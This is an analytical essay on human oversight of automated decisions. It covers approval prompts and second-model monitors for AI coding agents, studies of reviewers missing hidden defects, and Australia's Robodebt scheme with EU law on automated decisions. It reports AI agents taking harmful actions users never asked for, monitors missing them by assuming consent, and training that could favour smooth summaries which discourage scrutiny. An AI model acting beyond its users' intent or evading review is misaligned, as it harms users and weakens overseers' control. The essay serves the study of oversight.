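If harmful actions are common, an approval rate limits the share of them a reviewer could have caught. If 100 of 1,000 actions were harmful, a reviewer who approved 97 per cent, refusing 30, could have caught at most 30 per cent of the harmful ones. But if only one were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. A reviewer who approved 97 per cent would have refused at least 29 harmless actions and might still have approved the harmful one.

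Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of closer scrutiny. That may be right, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does. Finding out whether reviewers catch harmful actions requires testing them on known faults.

### Dangerous commands among routine ones

To test whether people refuse dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each coding session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

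The counts also indicate roughly how much a person would add to the second model. Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused six of those. If either the person or the model could stop a command, together they would have caught 89.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the model alone.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the vigilance decrement, but testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so a larger share of those who reached 50 may have been careless from the start.

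Anthropic sells the product and published these results to justify changing it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have harmed them, and a programmer responsible for a company's database would probably catch more. But even if real programmers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only about 54 per cent. The lack of a false override rate for either the testers or the model is a larger gap in the evidence.

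Anthropic's data from real use are less convincing. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### Faults in finished work

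A hidden fault in finished code can be harder to spot than a dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 programmers six short tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

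Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Carelessness explains only part of this. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, but their extra checks often could not reveal the defect. For example, one program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

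Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but the trend supports the worry that agents let people produce work they can't judge. Participants' success rate rose from 28 to 51 per cent after they saw their results from the first three tasks, but everyone got this feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a fault, and the prevalence effect suggests that people would miss a larger share of faults where they are rare.

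Better displays may not help much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge answers that an agent had found on the web. For half of the answers, a redesigned display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent because participants rejected fewer right answers, but they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display.

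The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record listed as met, even if the record was wrong. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Some participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed reasonable.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

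Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents need supervision while they work because nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance. But people who hand their work to an agent stop practising the skills they need to judge that work, and lose track of what the agent is doing. As the agent improves, they become less prepared for the rare case when it fails.

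Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains agents to win users' approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries over ones that invite scrutiny. They want to keep human reviewers but change their working conditions. They suggest planting known errors, grouping related actions for review, enforcing breaks, rotating staff and having people regularly work without AI. They do not test these remedies on people supervising agents.

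The best reply is that people adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. But some adaptation does seem to be happening. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Someone who has stopped reading individual approval prompts may still be supervising in these ways.

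Nobody has shown that these habits help people catch more faults. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of agents did about as well as other participants. That supports neither adaptation nor decline, but 36 people are too few to rule out either. The claim of lasting harm is plausible, but it relies heavily on research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The evidence that people miss faults today is much stronger than the evidence that supervising agents makes them worse at catching them over time.

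### Substitutes for approving every action

One substitute is to approve low-risk actions automatically and ask about the rest. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study of 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

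Some participants decided on every action. Others decided on only the ten that remained after a model had approved the eight it considered safe. The rest chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The table compares the results with Anthropic's. The percentages come from different tasks, so only those from the same test are directly comparable.

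| Arrangement | Test | Unwanted actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | Planted commands (Anthropic) | 13.6% |
| Second model decides | Planted commands (Anthropic) | 89% |
| Second model decides | 52 real actions (Anthropic) | 83% |
| Person approves every action | Simulated day (Yan) | 59.6% |
| Person decides after a model approves safe actions | Simulated day (Yan) | 53.9% |
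| User's own standing rules | Simulated day (Yan) | 39.6% |

Asking people about fewer actions saved them eight decisions, apparently with little downside, but did not make them noticeably better at refusing the unwanted actions. Standing rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

If the model had refused everything it passed on to people, it would have stopped all seven unwanted actions, but also three of the eleven necessary ones. The people were therefore useful mainly for letting necessary work through. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside its instructions but something many users would welcome.

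People can also review an agent's plan before it starts. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people did not improve as much at stopping such actions once they were visible.

Preventing bad actions can still help a lot, even if the person overseeing the agent is no more alert. If that person stops half of the agent's bad actions, and reviewing the plan cuts those actions from ten to four, two get through instead of five. More involvement alone was not enough to get people to intervene. Interviews and comments in the study suggest that they did so when they could tell that their judgement was needed.

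Reviewing a random sample of actions takes less work than reviewing every action, but none of these studies measured how well it works for agents. Even a perfect reviewer who checks 5 per cent of actions will miss a one-off disaster 95 per cent of the time. If the same fault occurs 50 times, the chance that the sample includes at least one case is about 92 per cent. Sampling therefore suits repeated faults that people can undo, such as badly formatted files, but not faults such as the deletion of a database.

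Review by a second model has the best measured results. In an earlier evaluation, auto mode blocked 83 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. With so few cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 70 to 91 per cent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. If the agent and the second model share a blind spot, this sample may not reveal it.

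In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, so it makes sense to ask them in such cases.

The evidence supports replacing the approval prompt with a second model for routine commands, especially since many users already switch the prompts off, but it doesn't support removing people from decisions about what the agent should do or whether it may take an irreversible step. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A company that relies on such reviews should occasionally plant a dangerous command to check that reviewers are reading the prompts, because approval records can't show this.

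## Australia's automated welfare debts and the laws that require a human

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government removed most of the human checking from its system for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. Under the scheme, known as Robodebt, it demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people without a lawful basis. Nobody had first tested whether the software made fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced. European law, by contrast, requires human involvement in many automated decisions, although critics doubt that reviewers can fulfil the role it gives them.

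### What officers checked before Robodebt

Many Australian benefits depend on recipients' fortnightly earnings, which they report to the welfare agency, Centrelink. For years, the department that ran Centrelink had compared these reports with the annual earnings that employers gave the tax office. A mismatch doesn't prove that someone was overpaid, because they may have earned the money in months when they claimed nothing.

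Before Robodebt, a mismatch only started an investigation. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme, described the old process in an overview reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Each year, compliance officers examined about 20,000 files with the biggest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required employers to provide more detailed pay records. The department might raise a debt only after this review.

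Robodebt made recipients responsible for disproving their debts. The department wrote to people telling them to go online and explain a mismatch that could be five years old, although its website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters.

If people didn't reply, couldn't explain the mismatch or confirmed only the annual figure, the software used *income averaging*. It spread the employer's figure evenly over the employment period the employer had reported, which was often the whole financial year. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit someone had received, the software raised a debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

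### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100 in that fortnight. A shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, correctly reports no income and receives $500 in each of the other 13 fortnights, so she owes nothing.

Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no job. On that income she would have been entitled to only $50, so the software calculates that the government overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights. It bills her for $5,850, plus a penalty of $585.

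Averaging someone's income gives the right answer if they earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or irregular work. Deanna Amato, who brought the test case that ended the practice, had a debt of $2,754. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, says that Centrelink sent its letters to her old address and then seized her tax refund. After she sued, Centrelink recalculated the overpayment as $1.48, according to The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019).

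In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers had reviewed in a year. Its pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so it could have expected to decide most cases by averaging. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the court judgment that approved the latest settlement, gives the final totals. The government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,100 each, and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some may have received too much, but income averaging could not establish that.

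The government promised to refund what it had collected and paid a further $112 million under a 2021 settlement. The 2026 settlement adds as much as $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. Together, the settlements cost up to about $660 million on top of the refunds. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

### Faults that a reviewer could have caught

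An officer doing the old job would probably have caught the error in the shop worker's debt, because one payslip or phone call could show when she had worked. Someone reading the file might also have noticed that the software counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name.

An officer who only approved the software's results would have caught far fewer mistakes. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff did the work but still relied on the tax office's figure if a recipient didn't respond. They could have done every sum correctly and still demanded money that nobody owed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* identifies a change in how the department found facts and in the quality of information it was prepared to act on. Adding a human reviewer would not have fixed that problem unless the department also resumed its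 inquiries.

The rule itself was also faulty. The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply. Even an officer who applied an unlawful rule carefully would reach an unlawful result. Human involvement had not prevented an earlier failure of this kind. *The ghost of robodebt* (University of Sydney, 2025) reports that Centrelink used another unlawful method, income apportionment, to calculate more than 5.3 million debts between the early 1990s and 2020.

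A reassuring statistic also made the harm harder to see. According to The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system*, about 20 per cent of first letters led to no debt once people had supplied more information, and the Ombudsman found this consistent with the earlier manual process. But this figure counts only people who cleared themselves, so someone who got a false debt because they never saw the letter would be among the other 80 per cent.

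### What review provides besides accuracy

Review lets people contest a decision. People could appeal against a Robodebt, but the debt notices did not explain how the software had calculated the debt, which made it much harder to work out what was wrong and prepare an appeal. Some recipients couldn't get old payslips because their employer had gone out of business. A person hearing the case can ask for other evidence and consider facts that an online form has no box for.

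Human review can also make someone answerable for a decision. In Amato's case, the court's order stated that the information available could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the alleged debt. When software raises a debt by itself, there may be nobody who has examined the evidence and can be asked to justify the demand. Lawyers then have to work out who is responsible years later. The 2026 settlement covers a claim that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, so that claim did not go to trial.

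Finally, review can reveal that a rule is failing. An officer who calls ten people and finds that eight worked for only part of the year has reason to doubt averaging in other cases too. Appeals provided this kind of warning. Murphy (2021), approving the first settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, noted that a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions by the end of May 2017. The government neither followed those decisions nor appealed to a court to settle the question, and the scheme ran for another two and a half years.

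A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the inquiry's main message as "There should have been a human in the loop." The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made broader recommendations for automated decisions. It called for a clear route to review, explanations in plain language, rules that independent experts could inspect, and a body to audit such systems. These recommendations do not require a person to approve every decision, and open rules could have exposed income averaging before it produced any debts.

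### Article 22 and the credit score case

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person consents.

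Because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee sign whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain that the court considered the whole lending process. If the final decision depends decisively on an automated score, Article 22 can apply even though a person could decide otherwise.

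For example, a bank employee might have full authority over loans but in practice refuse everyone below a certain score. Calculating the score can then count as the automated decision. This test is sensible because it depends on what determines the result rather than on who signs the letter.

It is harder to apply when a reviewer usually agrees with the software, sometimes for good reason. An audit of a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). As with approval prompts for AI agents, a high rate of agreement alone can't show whether the reviewers exercised any judgement.

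### Article 14 and automation bias

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, a category that includes many uses in education, credit, asylum and criminal justice. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

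The Act is already in force, but its duties start at different times. As passed in 2024, Article 14 would apply from August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so organisations should check the amended timetable.

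A law like Article 14 might not have covered Robodebt, since dividing a year's income by 26 is ordinary arithmetic and probably not AI. Article 22 applies to automated decisions of any kind, whether or not they use AI. A provider can also exempt a system in one of the listed areas from the high-risk rules by deciding that it poses no significant risk. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this exception because it can cover software meant only to support a human decision, where automation bias can still do harm.

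### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that awareness is a state of mind and that a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias. If a caseworker approves software's wrong refusal of a benefit, she may have trusted the software too much, misread the file or made a reasonable judgement on poor evidence. Telling these explanations apart would usually require examining many decisions or running an experiment, which could be too slow and expensive for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine records such as how long a reviewer spent on each case.

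In many cases, people also disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the 80 per cent fairness threshold that the provider might have set. But the employer could consider the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law might use another standard. With so few applicants, selecting one more woman would remove the gap.

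The law also gives the duty only to the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions. The employer decides how many cases a reviewer must handle and whether she gets in trouble for overriding the software. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that both should have to act on the causes of automation bias, and that technical standards should refer to the latest research on it. This is better than a warning notice, because warnings only partly reduced people's errors in experiments.

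### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that these policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems because they ask people to do something they can't do well. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his warning that the policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm.

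The experiments on human reviewers support a weaker version of Green's first claim. People often miss a large share of a machine's errors, but they catch some, and in breast screening they removed thousands of false alarms. His second claim could be true even if reviewers are useful. A government could cite a reviewer who catches a fifth of errors as a reason to adopt software that it would otherwise have had to fix.

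Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead. Robodebt would probably have failed at the first stage, because the department launched it without properly evaluating the pilots.

However, this tests only the new system. A court could keep bail judges who do worse than a risk score simply because nobody had yet shown that oversight of the score works. An agency could avoid this by also testing its existing staff on the same cases, which would show whether the new system is an improvement.

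### Reviewers without power

The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research by Sterz and colleagues:

- The system gives the reviewer a way to intervene and override it.
- The reviewer has the information needed to understand and evaluate its decisions.
- The reviewer has real authority to override it.
- The reviewer's intentions fit the role, for example by putting fairness above speed.

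Polish job centres met the first condition but failed the others. Between 2014 and 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally change a person's group, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some managers discouraged or banned overrides.

The fourth condition may be the hardest to meet, because an employer's goals shape those of its staff. The EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests first. It also uses Robodebt as an example, and says staff passed debt notices without proper review because of performance targets. The Royal Commission's overview puts more emphasis on the plan to take staff out of the process. The scheme went through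 several versions, so both accounts could be accurate.

A powerless reviewer can make a system less accountable if she takes the blame when something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns against using reviewers as scapegoats and wants investigators to ask why the system and its procedures allowed the mistake. An agency that gives a reviewer 30 seconds per case should be held responsible for the errors she misses.

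### When a weak check is still worth having

The best reply to Green is that a poor check can still do more good than harm. If officers had reviewed every Robodebt and cancelled only one in ten, about 43,000 people would have escaped an unlawful demand. The average debt was $4,100, so the reviews would have removed an average of about $400 of unlawful debt each. If officers had also cancelled some valid debts, the government would have lost money, but that is usually less harmful than making a poor person pay a debt they don't owe.

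A weak check is especially useful against a fault that affects many cases. Suppose half of all averaged debts are wrong, and an officer recognises only a fifth of the wrong ones. In a sample of 50, she would on average find five wrong debts and miss 20. Finding five should be enough to make an agency investigate the rule.

This reply works only if somebody acts on what the officer finds. It also does not justify adopting software with known faults, or dropping other safeguards because a person is present. The tribunal identified the central mistake in 29 decisions, which covered a tiny fraction of the debts, but the government continued the scheme. The Royal Commission therefore recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems, and a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal decisions.
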